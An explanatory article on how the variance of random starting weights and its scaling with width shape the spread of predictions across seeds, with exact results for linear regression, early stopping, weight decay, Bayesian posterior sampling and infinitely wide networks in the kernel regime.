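# How the scale of random starting weights affects the spread of predictions from trained neural networks

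## Random starting weights and the spread of trained predictions

A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The multipliers in the sums are the weights. A weighted sum and its nonlinear function together form a neuron, and the number of neurons in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) is the network's width, N. Training means searching for weights that make the network's outputs match the right answers on a set of examples.

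The usual search method is gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are, and each step moves the weights a little in the direction opposite to the gradient, which points where the loss rises fastest. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient from a few examples at a time. Adam, a popular variant, also divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. All these methods need starting weights, which in practice are random. Two networks with the same design and training data therefore finish with different weights and usually make somewhat different predictions. The size of the difference in predictions depends on the variance of the starting weights and on how that variance changes with the network's width.

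Why start at random at all? If all neurons in a hidden layer began with identical weights, they would compute the same number, receive the same gradient and take the same step for ever, and a layer of 256 neurons would do the work of one. The textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Numerical Stability and Initialization* checks this on a layer of 16 neurons. With constant weights, the largest difference between the gradients of two neurons is 0.00. With random weights of the same scale it is between 0.09 and 0.21, depending on the software. The random numbers come from a generator whose own starting number is the seed, so "another seed" is shorthand for another random start. (In most software the seed also sets the order of the training examples. Here it means the starting weights only.)

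Isotropic Gaussian initialisation, the simplest method, draws each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance σ². The standard deviation σ is the initialisation scale. The network's p weights form a point w in p-dimensional space, with probability density proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/(2σ²)). The method is isotropic because this density depends only on the distance from the origin, so all directions in weight space are equally likely.

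### Why the variance depends on width

Few people use a single σ for a whole deep network, because signals would shrink or grow exponentially with depth. If a neuron has k inputs (its fan-in), each with mean square q, and independent weights with mean zero and variance τ², its weighted sum has variance kτ²q. Each layer therefore multiplies the signal's mean square by kτ², or by half of that with ReLU. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient's mean square in the same way. In Dive into Deep Learning's example, a ReLU network of width 256 with τ = 0.01 multiplies the gradient's mean square by 0.0128 per layer, which leaves about 10⁻¹⁷ of it after nine layers. With τ = 1 the factor is 128, and the gradient's mean square grows about 10¹⁹-fold over the same nine layers.

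The remedy is to tie the variance to the number of connections. The usual reference for LeCun's rule, a variance of 1/fan-in, which makes kτ² equal to one, is *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998). Gradients depend instead on the fan-out, the number of neurons a layer feeds, so Glorot and Bengio (2010) proposed 2/(fan-in + fan-out) as a compromise in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used 2/fan-in to make up for the half of the signal that ReLU removes. In their test with 30 layers, a network with He's rule trained while one with Glorot's stalled; with 22 layers both trained, and neither was clearly more accurate. All of these rules were derived only to keep signals at a steady size, so any effect they have on the differences between trained networks is incidental.

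Weights drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/fan-in are isotropic within a layer, since all weights in a layer share the same fan-in. Glorot and Bengio instead drew from a uniform distribution, which has the same variance in every direction but is not strictly isotropic because it fills a cube. The weights are not isotropic across layers with different fan-ins. In a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the first-layer weights have variance 1/784 and the output weights have variance 1/100, so the distribution of starting weights is 2.8 times as wide along the output weights as along the first-layer weights.

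Writing each weight as W = s·w removes the stretch. Here s = 1/√(fan-in) is a constant multiplier that training does not change, and w is the trainable number, with variance one. Every trainable number in the network then has the same starting variance, the start is isotropic across all layers, and the untrained network computes exactly what it did before. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) uses this convention throughout, with all trainable weights initially drawn from a standard normal distribution and the scale set by the multipliers.

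The change does affect training, though. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to w is s times the gradient with respect to W. A step with learning rate η therefore moves w by ηs times the gradient with respect to W, and moves W by ηs² times that same gradient. With s² = 1/100, the layer trains as if its learning rate were a hundredth of the nominal one. Yang and Hu (2020) point out in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that moving scale between the draw and the multiplier in effect gives each layer its own learning rate. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) works out the correction for several optimisers. Restoring the original training requires dividing the layer's learning rate by s² under SGD but only by s under Adam, whose steps do not depend on the gradient's size. A theorem about isotropic starts can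 therefore apply to networks with 1/fan-in weights, provided that the learning rates match layer by layer.

### Seed spread and its neighbours

For a fixed training set D, let f(x) be the trained network's output at input x. The seed spread at x is the variance of f(x) over the random starting weights. If two networks are trained from independent starts, the expected squared difference between their outputs at x is twice the seed spread, so half the squared difference from a single pair gives a noisy estimate. An ensemble that averages the outputs of M such networks has a variance of 1/M times the seed spread.

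Predictions would also change with a different sample of training data. The law of total variance separates the two sources. With θ₀ for the starting weights,

Var[f(x)] = E_D[ Var_θ₀( f(x) | D ) ] + Var_D( E_θ₀[ f(x) | D ] ).

E_D[Var_θ₀] is the seed spread, averaged over training sets. Var_D(E_θ₀) is the variance that even an infinitely large ensemble would have when the training set changes, so averaging over seeds cannot reduce it. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, applied this split to real networks, training 100 at each width with ten training sets and ten seeds. Their seed term includes all randomness in optimisation, including the order of the examples, so if anything it overstates the starting weights' share of the variance.

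*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) defines a variance over seeds at fixed data and a variance over data at a fixed seed. These two need not add up to the total variance. Suppose the prediction were a product ab, where a depends only on the seed and b only on the data, both with mean zero and variance one. The total variance is 1, but varying the seed alone gives 1 on average, and so does varying the data alone. If the seed variance is averaged over datasets, the law of total variance attributes all of the total to the seed. This is reasonable because an infinite ensemble over seeds would predict zero for any training set.

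Seed spread is different from variation in test accuracy, the share of test examples that a classifier gets right. Two networks that are each right on 90% of the examples can disagree on as many as 20% of them if they make their errors on different examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a training recipe with an average accuracy of 94.42% in which some seeds exceed 95%, which is over a tenth fewer errors than average. To check whether such seeds are really better, the study split the test data in two and tested whether the runs that did well on one half also did well on the other, using 60,000 networks for each length of training. It concludes that the differences in accuracy are almost entirely noise from the finite test set. Networks can be this similar in overall quality and still make different predictions on individual examples.

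The spread of predictions is also often confused with the effect of σ on average performance. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image classifier from starting scales between 0.1 and 2.5, took the mean test accuracy over ten seeds at each scale, and subtracted the lowest mean from the highest. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, the gap was 26.5 percentage points. This is a large effect of initialisation, but because it compares means over seeds, it doesn't show how much networks with the same σ differ from one another. The gap could be 26.5 points even if every seed at a given σ produced the same predictions.

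### The untrained output, and three ways to scale with width

Before training, the seed spread is simply the variance of the output of a random network, and a small example gives it exactly. Take one hidden layer of N ReLU neurons and no additive constants:

f(x) = s · Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to N.

Here uᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, vᵢ is its output weight, φ is ReLU and s is a multiplier. All weights are independent normal draws with mean zero and variance σ². The mean of f(x) over seeds is zero. Because the vᵢ are independent with mean zero, the cross-terms between neurons vanish and the variances add:

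Var[f(x)] = s² · N · σ² · E[φ(u·x)²].

The sum u·x is normal with variance σ²‖x‖², and ReLU keeps half of its mean square, so E[φ(u·x)²] = σ²‖x‖²/2. Hence

Var[f(x)] = s² · N · σ⁴‖x‖²/2.

The variance of the untrained output is σ⁴‖x‖²/2 at any width when s = 1/√N, because the factors of N cancel. When s = 1/N, it is σ⁴‖x‖²/(2N). For σ = 1 and ‖x‖² = 2, the standard deviation is therefore 1 at any width with s = 1/√N, while with s = 1/N it is 0.1 at a hundred neurons and 0.01 at ten thousand.

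The variance of this network's output is proportional to σ⁴ because each of its two layers of weights contributes a factor of σ². Doubling σ therefore multiplies the variance by 16. In a ReLU network with five layers of weights, doubling σ would multiply it by 1,024. A modest change in the initialisation scale can therefore greatly change the function from which training starts.

Whether this initial variance matters later depends on how the network trains, and theory distinguishes two regimes. In the kernel regime, also called lazy training, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of the output's gradients at two inputs, then stays fixed and determines how a training step on one input changes the prediction on the other. Part of the untrained output's variance survives training in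 this regime, even at infinite width. In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the hidden layers change substantially in response to the data, so the kernel changes too and the linear model no longer describes the network well.

The multiplier largely determines which regime the network is in, because it sets how far each weight must move to change the output. The table gives the scalings for the output layer of a network with one hidden layer, following Yang and Hu; η is a constant that does not depend on width.

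| Scaling | Variance of output weights | Multiplier on the output sum | SGD learning rate | Size of untrained output | Regime at infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/N | 1 | η/N | order 1 | kernel |
| NTK | 1 | 1/√N | η | order 1 | kernel |
| Mean-field | 1 | 1/N | ηN | order 1/√N | feature learning |
| Mean-field, μP form | 1/N | 1/√N | η | order 1/√N | feature learning |

In standard scaling, the learning rate has to fall as 1/N because a step at a fixed rate changes each of the N output weights by an amount that does not shrink with width, and together these changes would move the output by an amount of order N. *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019) likewise reports that the largest stable learning rate falls as 1/width in the standard scheme and is constant in the NTK scheme. In mean-field scaling, the multiplier shrinks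 every gradient by a factor of N, so the learning rate must grow to compensate. With one hidden layer, the μP row (for "maximal update parametrisation", Yang and Hu's own proposal) is equivalent to the mean-field row with the weights rescaled; its input weights have variance 1/N and a multiplier of √N. In deeper networks, as Everett and colleagues show, all four schemes treat the layers between hidden layers alike at the start and differ only at the output.

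Standard and NTK scaling give the same untrained function, but they don't train it in quite the same way. With a single learning rate of η/N, the input weights learn N times more slowly under standard scaling than under NTK scaling, and at large width only the output layer of this small network trains appreciably. To make training match, each layer needs its own learning rate.

The word "kernel" in the standard row holds for squared-error loss but may not hold for cross-entropy loss, which scores the probability given to the right answer. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) still describes standard scaling as the most common in practice, and notes that the lazy behaviour of NTK networks extends to it at infinite width. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) repeats that, with squared-error loss, standard scaling with a single learning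 rate fails to give feature learning that holds up as width grows. But classifiers and language models mostly train on cross-entropy loss. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) proved that with this loss the learning rate can fall as slowly as 1/√N. The raw outputs then grow without limit as the network widens, yet training stays stable and the hidden layers keep learning features. In their experiments, the best learning rates often fell at about this slower rate. An ordinary wide classifier may therefore start with an output of order 1, as an NTK network does, and still train outside the kernel regime.

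## Linear regression, where the answer is exact

A linear model has no hidden layer. Its output is f(x) = θ·x, a weighted sum of the p numbers in the input, and training adjusts the p weights in θ. Its seed spread has an exact formula, and the same formula holds for very wide networks with a kernel in place of the raw inputs. Let the n training inputs be the rows of a matrix X, let y hold their labels, and let the loss be half the summed squared error, ½‖Xθ − y‖². The starting weights θ₀ are isotropic with variance σ².

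If the training inputs span all p directions, which requires n ≥ p, exactly one θ minimises the loss. Gradient descent reaches it from any starting weights, so the seed spread is zero. With more weights than examples, infinitely many θ fit the data perfectly, and the starting weights determine which one training finds.

### Where gradient descent ends

The gradient of the loss is Xᵀ(Xθ − y). This is a weighted sum of the training inputs, in which each input's weight is the current error on that example. Every step therefore stays within the span of the training inputs. Let P⊥ be the projection onto the directions perpendicular to all of them. The component P⊥θ never changes, so it ends training at its starting value, P⊥θ₀. Within the span, the loss is a bowl with a single lowest point, which gradient descent reaches if the learning rate is small enough. That point is X⁺y, where X⁺ is the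 pseudoinverse of X, and it is the shortest weight vector that fits the data. The trained weights are the sum of the two components:

θ = P⊥θ₀ + X⁺y.

DeVore, Hanin and Petrova give this argument in *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) and point out that the length of P⊥θ₀ is the distance between the trained weights and the shortest solution. The argument also holds for SGD, because the gradient from a batch is still a sum of training inputs. It fails for Adam, which scales each weight's step separately and so moves the weights out of the span.

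The prediction at a new input x is x·X⁺y + x·P⊥θ₀. Only x·P⊥θ₀ differs between seeds. It equals (P⊥x)·θ₀, a weighted sum of independent starting weights, so its variance is

Var[f(x)] = σ²‖P⊥x‖².

Here P⊥x is the part of x that lies outside the span of the training inputs, or the unseen part for short.

Suppose a linear model has one training input, (1, 0), with label 1. Training sets the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at its random starting value, which has variance σ². The prediction for a test input (0.6, 0.8) is then 0.6 plus 0.8 times that starting value. The unseen part of the test input is (0, 0.8), so the seed spread is 0.64σ², which is 0.64 for σ = 1 and 0.0064 for σ = 0.1. The variance before training was σ², so training removed 36% of it. A second training input at (0, 1) would remove the rest.

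The labels do not appear in the formula. Changing the label from 1 to 50, or adding noise to it, moves every seed's prediction by the same amount. The shape of the starting distribution doesn't matter either, because the derivation uses only its variance. Uniform starting weights would give the same spread as normal ones with the same variance.

### What isotropy contributes

Suppose the starting weights have a general covariance matrix C, so that some weights vary more than others or vary together. Gradient descent still ends at P⊥θ₀ + X⁺y, and the seed spread becomes

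Var[f(x)] = xᵀP⊥CP⊥x.

When the weights have different starting variances, the spread depends on the direction of the unseen part as well as its length. For example, with three weights, starting variances of 1, 1 and 0.01, and a training input of (1, 0, 0), the test inputs (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) have unseen parts of equal length, but their seed spreads are 0.64 and 0.0064. With equal starting variances, the two spreads would be the same. The first weight's starting variance has no effect on either spread because the training example determines that weight.

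When C = σ²I, the spread across seeds depends only on the initialisation scale σ and the length of the unseen part of the test input. Rotating all the inputs together therefore doesn't change the spread.

*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) studies random Gaussian inputs with an average squared length of one and labels from a "teacher", another linear model with random weights. When n < p, training leaves the weights unchanged along a fraction 1 − n/p of the directions in weight space, called the frozen subspace. The unseen part of a test input therefore has an average squared length of 1 − n/p, and the average seed spread over test inputs is σ²(1 − n/p). A model with 10,000 weights and 1,000 examples keeps 90% of its initial variance, however long it trains.

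This variance adds directly to the error of a single model. For low label noise, Advani and Saxe found a test error of about (σ_T² + σ²)(1 − n/p) plus the noise variance, where σ_T² is the variance of the teacher's weights. Averaging predictions over many seeds or starting from zero would remove the σ² term. A linear model can start from zero because it has no hidden neurons that need to differ, but a deep linear network, which stacks several layers without nonlinear functions, cannot. *Minnorm training* (2018) reports that three-layer linear networks with 300 hidden units and 150 examples train quickly at a weight scale of 1, but have higher test error under ordinary gradient descent. The paper's training method removes the weights' component in the unseen directions.

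### Stopping early

The formula so far assumes that training runs to convergence. To see what happens before that, let the learning rate be very small and measure time t as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Let v₁, …, v_p be the eigenvectors of XᵀX, which are perpendicular directions of length one, and let hᵢ be their eigenvalues. Each hᵢ is the curvature of the loss along vᵢ, and it is zero in the unseen directions. The weights approach their final value along each vᵢ independently, and Advani and Saxe's solution shows the remaining distance shrinking as e^(−hᵢt). A fraction e^(−hᵢt) of the starting weight is thus still present at time t, and

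Var[f(x)] = σ² Σᵢ e^(−2hᵢt) (vᵢ·x)².

At t = 0 this is σ²‖x‖², the variance of the untrained output. As t grows, only the terms with hᵢ = 0 remain, and they sum to σ²‖P⊥x‖². Stopping early therefore leaves extra spread across random seeds, from directions the model has only partly learned. In the two-weight example the spread is σ²(0.64 + 0.36e^(−2t)), or about 0.69σ² at t = 1. If the training input were (0.1, 0) instead of (1, 0), the curvature would be a hundred times smaller and the spread at t = 1 would still be 0.99σ².

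The extra spread lasts longest when there are about as many examples as weights. For Advani and Saxe's random inputs, the smallest non-zero curvature is about (1 − √(n/p))², which is 0.086 with half as many examples as weights and close to zero when the numbers are equal. A model with n = p has almost no unseen directions, but it can still keep some of its starting weights after very long training. Advani and Saxe found that the excess test error in this case grows as √(σ_T² + σ²) with low label noise and the best stopping time, so large starting weights still increase test error. With clearly more examples than weights, the dependence on σ disappears.

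Practitioners often use early stopping in place of ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ‖θ‖². The two methods give similar results when the weights start at zero. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that stopping at time t gives an expected error in the weights at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. Advani and Saxe tuned both methods and found that their test errors differed by less than 3%. The methods are less alike when the weights start at random values, because the ridge loss has a single minimum, so ridge regression has no seed spread, while early stopping preserves more of the start than full training does.

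### Weight decay

Weight decay of strength λ pulls the weights towards zero at every step. In an unseen direction nothing else moves the weights, so they shrink as e^(−λt) and their variance shrinks as e^(−2λt). In the other directions, the factor e^(−hᵢt) becomes e^(−(hᵢ+λ)t). Weight decay therefore multiplies every term in the sum for the seed spread, and so the whole spread, by e^(−2λt), whether or not training has converged. In the two-weight example with λ = 0.01, the spread at t = 100 is 0.087σ² instead of 0.64σ². Weight decay also makes the fit slightly worse, as the prediction at the training input settles at 0.99 instead of 1.

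Weight decay removes the spread between seeds only if training lasts long enough relative to 1/λ. With a small λ, a run can fit its data perfectly long before the weight components that the data doesn't constrain have decayed. At that point, predictions from two seeds will differ almost as much as they would without decay.

A similar calculation applies to AdamW, a version of Adam widely used for language models, which multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step before adding the gradient update. After T steps, the coefficient on the starting weights is the product of all T factors. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) approximates this product as exp(−cT), where c is the average of ηλ over the steps. With a typical weight decay of λ = 0.1 and an average learning rate η of 10⁻⁴, the coefficient takes about 460,000 steps to fall to 1%.

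*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) computed such coefficients for language models. In a model with 124 million parameters, the starting weights' coefficient was still clearly above zero at the end of training. In OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to nothing by the end, as had those from the first 10% in Llama 3 405B, assuming its weight decay was 0.1. The starting weights decay for longer than any update, so their direct contribution had also decayed to nothing in both of these larger models.

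Under gradient descent with weight decay, a linear model's updates never enter directions absent from the training data, so no randomness remains there once the starting weights have decayed. In a neural network, the starting weights also affect every later gradient. That effect can remain after the starting weights have decayed, so two networks trained from different seeds may still disagree.

### When different seeds sample a Bayesian posterior

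The spread can also be interpreted as Bayesian uncertainty. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we believe the true weights θ come from N(0, σ²I) and the labels contain no noise. This belief is the prior, and conditioning it on the data gives the posterior. The data fix the component of θ in the span of the training inputs at X⁺y. The component perpendicular to that span keeps its prior distribution, because perpendicular components of an isotropic normal vector are independent. The posterior is therefore the distribution of P⊥θ₀ + X⁺y with θ₀ drawn from the prior, which is exactly the distribution of the trained weights.

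Each training run thus produces one exact sample from the posterior, and the seed spread equals the posterior variance of the prediction. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, credit this "sample-then-optimise" procedure to Matthews and co-authors (2017). Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, prove that with an isotropic prior and fewer examples (n) than weights (p), the variance of this posterior equals the prior variance in p − n directions, even when the labels are noisy.

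An ensemble's spread alone therefore cannot show how uncertain a prediction should be. Lowering σ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the spread a hundredfold without any new data, because it amounts to adopting a much narrower prior.

The equivalence also requires an isotropic start. Suppose the two starting weights have variances 1 and 0.01, and the single training input is (1, 1)/√2 with label 0. At the perpendicular input (1, −1)/√2, predictions after gradient descent have a variance of 0.505 across seeds, while the posterior variance under the matching prior is only 0.020. The training example fixes the sum of the weights at zero. Under the prior, the second weight is likely to be small, so the first is likely to be small too. But gradient descent with one learning rate changes both weights equally, regardless of their starting variances. Giving each weight a learning rate proportional to its starting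 variance restores the match, since this is the same as training rescaled weights from an isotropic start.

Noisy labels require a different loss. If the label noise has variance ν², one posterior sample comes from drawing θ₀ from the prior and fresh noise ε from N(0, ν²I), and then minimising

‖Xθ − (y + ε)‖²/ν² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²/σ².

The penalty pulls the weights towards their own starting point, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero and would destroy the spread. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) uses this loss with y set to zero, which yields the sample's deviation from the posterior mean. It traces the method to Papandreou and Yuille (2010). *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) writes the minimiser as the prior draw plus a correction. Computing that correction directly takes time proportional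 to the cube of the number of examples, which is one reason to find the minimum by gradient descent.

Without these changes, training to a perfect fit on noisy labels gives too small a spread. In the original two-weight example with σ = ν = 1, the posterior variance at (0.6, 0.8) is 0.82, while plain training gives 0.64. The missing 0.18 comes from uncertainty about the first weight, which plain training sets equal to the noisy label.

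### From linear models to a theorem about networks

Neal and colleagues used the linear result to argue that seed spread should vanish as networks grow. Their Proposition 1 concerns a linear model with p > n, fixed inputs, label noise of variance ν² and starting weights drawn from N(0, I/p). The variance over both seeds and noise is

Var[f(x)] = ‖P⊥x‖²/p + ν² xᵀ(XᵀX)⁺x.

The term ‖P⊥x‖²/p is the spread across seeds when σ² = 1/p, and the rest comes from the noise. Averaged over the training inputs, the seed term is zero and the noise term is ν²r/n, where r is the number of linearly independent training inputs. Neal and colleagues conclude that the variance does not grow with the number of parameters here, although it does when p < n.

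The seed term shrinks as p grows only if ‖P⊥x‖² grows more slowly than p. If each extra weight comes with an extra input coordinate of typical size one, ‖P⊥x‖² is about p − n, so the seed term rises towards 1.

Their Theorem 1 extends the argument to networks under four assumptions. The weight space splits into a subspace M, of relatively small dimension, that matters for the task, and its perpendicular complement. Training ignores the weights' component in the complement. It reaches the same component in M from every start. The starting weights come from N(0, I/p). Finally, the prediction is L-Lipschitz in the complement, meaning that moving the weights there by a distance δ changes the prediction by at most Lδ. Then

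Var[f(x)] ≤ C·2L²/p,

where C is a universal constant. The proof uses a property of normal distributions in many dimensions: a function with limited sensitivity to its inputs rarely strays far from its mean, however many inputs it has. For a starting variance of σ² the same proof gives a bound proportional to σ²L². In the linear model L is ‖P⊥x‖, so the bound matches the exact answer up to the constant.

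The bound goes to zero only if L grows more slowly than √p, a condition that Neal and colleagues state. An ordinary initialisation can violate this condition. An example is the network with one hidden layer from the previous section, f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢφ(uᵢ·x), with output weights of variance 1/N and input weights of variance 1. If the input weights are frozen at their random values and only the output weights are trained, the model is linear in its p = N trainable weights, with the hidden neurons' outputs φ(uᵢ·x) as its inputs. It then meets all four assumptions exactly. For an input of length one, each φ(uᵢ·x) has mean square ½, so the vector of hidden outputs has squared length of about N/2. Training on n examples removes at most n directions from this vector. The remainder still has a squared length proportional to N, unless the training examples already determine the prediction at x. L therefore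 grows as √N, and L²/p stays constant.

The exact variance also stays constant in this case. With the earlier training input (1, 0) and test input (0.6, 0.8), averaging over the hidden weights gives L² ≈ 0.27N for large N. The seed spread is therefore about 0.27 at any large width, compared with 0.5 before training. Mean-field scaling would give about 0.27/N. The theorem thus supports a spread that shrinks to zero as width grows under mean-field scaling, but not under standard scaling.

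When the input weights are also trained, sensitivity to the output weights alone already grows as √N, and other assumptions become doubtful. The output now contains products of weights, so no finite L holds across the whole weight space. There is also no general reason why a network should reach the same component in M from every start. Neal and colleagues call their assumptions strong and cite experiments in which the number of directions that matter for a task does not change as models grow. Maddox and colleagues provide some further support, having found directions in trained deep networks along which changing the weights barely affected predictions, even on test inputs. However, they perturbed networks that had already finished training, which does not show that independent starts lead to the same function. Neal and colleagues also found that variance across seeds fell with width, but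 they used standard scaling, for which their theorem does not predict the fall.

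## Infinitely wide networks trained in the kernel regime

The theory of infinitely wide networks does not require Neal and colleagues' assumption that every start leads training to the same result in the directions that matter. Under NTK scaling, an infinitely wide network behaves as a linear model throughout training, even though all of its layers train, and its seed spread again has an exact formula. The formula uses the covariance K of the untrained outputs and the tangent kernel Θ, both of which are functions of a pair of inputs.

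### The untrained network is a Gaussian process

Take again the network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ vᵢφ(uᵢ·x).

At a fixed input, the N terms of the sum are independent and share one distribution, with mean zero and finite variance. By the central limit theorem, their sum divided by √N approaches a normal distribution as N grows. The outputs at several inputs likewise approach a joint normal distribution. A random function with this property at every finite set of inputs is called a Gaussian process. Here its mean is zero, so the covariance describes it completely:

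K(x, x′) = σ² E[φ(u·x)φ(u·x′)].

*Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits this result for one hidden layer to Radford Neal (1996). In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017), Lee, Bahri and colleagues extended it to deep networks by letting the hidden layers become infinitely wide one after another. Once the inputs to a layer are independent Gaussian processes, each sum in that layer also has many independent terms, so the same argument applies again.

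With ReLU, K has a closed form. If ψ is the angle between the two inputs,

K(x, x′) = σ⁴‖x‖‖x′‖ (sin ψ + (π − ψ) cos ψ)/(2π).

For σ = 1 and inputs of length one, this is 0.5 when the inputs coincide, 0.159 when they are at right angles and 0 when they point in opposite directions. Seeds that give a high output at one input therefore tend to give high outputs at nearby inputs. Because of this correlation, fitting the training data removes some of the spread at other inputs.

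### Why every seed has the same tangent kernel

For the network above, the inner product of the gradients at x and x′ is

Θ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(uᵢ·x)φ(uᵢ·x′) + (x·x′)(1/N) Σᵢ vᵢ²φ′(uᵢ·x)φ′(uᵢ·x′),

where φ′ is the slope of φ. The output weights contribute the first term and the input weights the second. Both are averages over N independent neurons, so they settle at their expected values as N grows. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large &amp; Infinite Width* (2023) gives the law of large numbers as the reason in deep networks too. The output f behaves differently because its sum is divided by √N instead of N, which leaves fluctuations of order 1. Two infinitely wide networks with different seeds therefore compute different functions at the start but have the same tangent kernel.

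The kernel also stays the same during training. The gradient with respect to a single output weight is of order 1/√N. If each of the N output weights moves by about 1/√N in the direction that reduces the error, the output changes by order 1, which is enough to fit the data. Each weight starts at order 1, so its relative change vanishes as the network widens, and the gradients hardly change.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved both facts for deep networks with smooth nonlinear functions. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that with squared-error loss and a learning rate below a critical value, the output of a network of width N stays within order 1/√N of the linear model's output throughout training. Under standard scaling, the tangent kernel grows without limit as the network widens (*Neural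 Tangent Kernel*, survey, 2022), but a learning rate of η/N compensates.

### The trained function and its spread

Let f₀ be the untrained function, and let f₀(X) be the vector of its outputs on the n training inputs. The row vector Θ(x, X) contains the kernel values between x and each training input, and the n × n matrix Θ(X, X) contains the values between each pair of training inputs.

Each gradient step changes the output at x by a sum of the current training errors, weighted by Θ(x, X). Because Θ never changes, all the steps together change the output by Θ(x, X)a, where a is a list of n numbers that is the same for every x. At the end of training, the outputs on the training inputs have moved from f₀(X) to the labels y. Hence Θ(X, X)a = y − f₀(X), and solving for a gives

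f(x) = f₀(x) + Q(y − f₀(X)), with Q = Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹.

Q has one entry for each training example, equal to the change in the prediction at x when the output on that example changes by one.

The term Qy is the same for every seed. The random part is f₀(x) − Qf₀(X), which is the error in guessing the starting function at x from its values on the training inputs. Its variance is

Var[f(x)] = K(x,x) + QK(X,X)Qᵀ − 2QK(X,x).

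The width N does not appear in this formula. At infinite width, Θ and therefore Q are the same for every seed, but f₀ is still random, so widening a network under NTK scaling does not reduce its seed spread to zero. The labels do not appear in the formula either, as in linear regression.

Suppose there is one training input x₁, with K(x,x) = K(x₁,x₁) = 1, K(x,x₁) = 0.5 and Q = 0.4. The spread at x is

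1 + 0.4² − 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.76,

so training has removed 24% of the initial variance. At x₁ itself Q is 1 and the spread is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, because every seed fits the label. If training stops when the output at x₁ is halfway to its label, Q is only 0.2 and the spread at x is 0.84.

For the ReLU network with σ = 1, the earlier training input (1, 0) and test input (0.6, 0.8) give a K of 0.5 at each input and 0.339 between them, and a Θ of 1 at each input and 0.550 between them. Q is then 0.550, and training reduces the spread from 0.5 to 0.279. Training only the output weights reduced it to 0.270 in the same example in the previous section, so training the input weights as well hardly affects the spread here.

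Lee and colleagues checked the formula on 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, trained by gradient descent on 128 examples. They plotted the mean and variance of the outputs at points on the line between two training inputs. Both followed the theory closely throughout training.

Some features of the starting function f₀ survive training better than others. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, showed that training a network with one hidden ReLU layer and a single numerical input adds a smooth correction to f₀. Apart from a linear adjustment to the data, this correction has the smallest total squared second derivative of any that makes the network fit, with some inputs weighted more heavily than others. It can cancel a slow trend in f₀ but not the wiggles between training points. Those wiggles differ from seed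 to seed and make up much of the final spread.

### How the spread grows with the starting weights

In a ReLU network without biases (trainable constants added to the weighted sums), each of the L layers of weights contributes a factor of σ to the untrained output. Multiplying every starting weight by a positive number c therefore multiplies the covariance K by c^(2L).

Multiplying all the starting weights by c multiplies the gradient with respect to each weight by c^(L−1), because that gradient contains the weights of the other L − 1 layers. Θ is therefore multiplied by c^(2L−2). This factor cancels in Q, which is the product of Θ(x, X) and Θ(X, X)⁻¹. Every term of the variance formula contains K exactly once, so the seed spread after training is multiplied by the same factor as K, which is c^(2L).

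For L = 3 and c = 1.5, the factor is 1.5⁶, or about 11.4. Halving the same network's starting weights divides the spread by 64. The average prediction over seeds, Qy, does not change. A linear model has L = 1, which gives the σ² from the previous section.

The rule applies to networks that have finished training, and scale also affects how long training takes. With L = 3, halving the weights divides Θ by 16, so training at the same learning rate takes 16 times as long. Multiplying the weights by 1.5 makes Θ five times as large, and the largest stable learning rate falls to about a fifth. After equal numbers of steps, a network with small starting weights may retain a larger share of its starting function, which partly hides the effect of scale on the spread of predictions. At very small scales the rule fails because the weights must move far from their starting values, which changes the kernel.

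The cancellation in Q also requires every layer's weights to grow by the same factor. If only the output weights of the one-hidden-layer network are scaled up by a factor of c, the input weights' contribution to Θ grows by a factor of c² while the output weights' contribution stays the same, so Q changes along with K.

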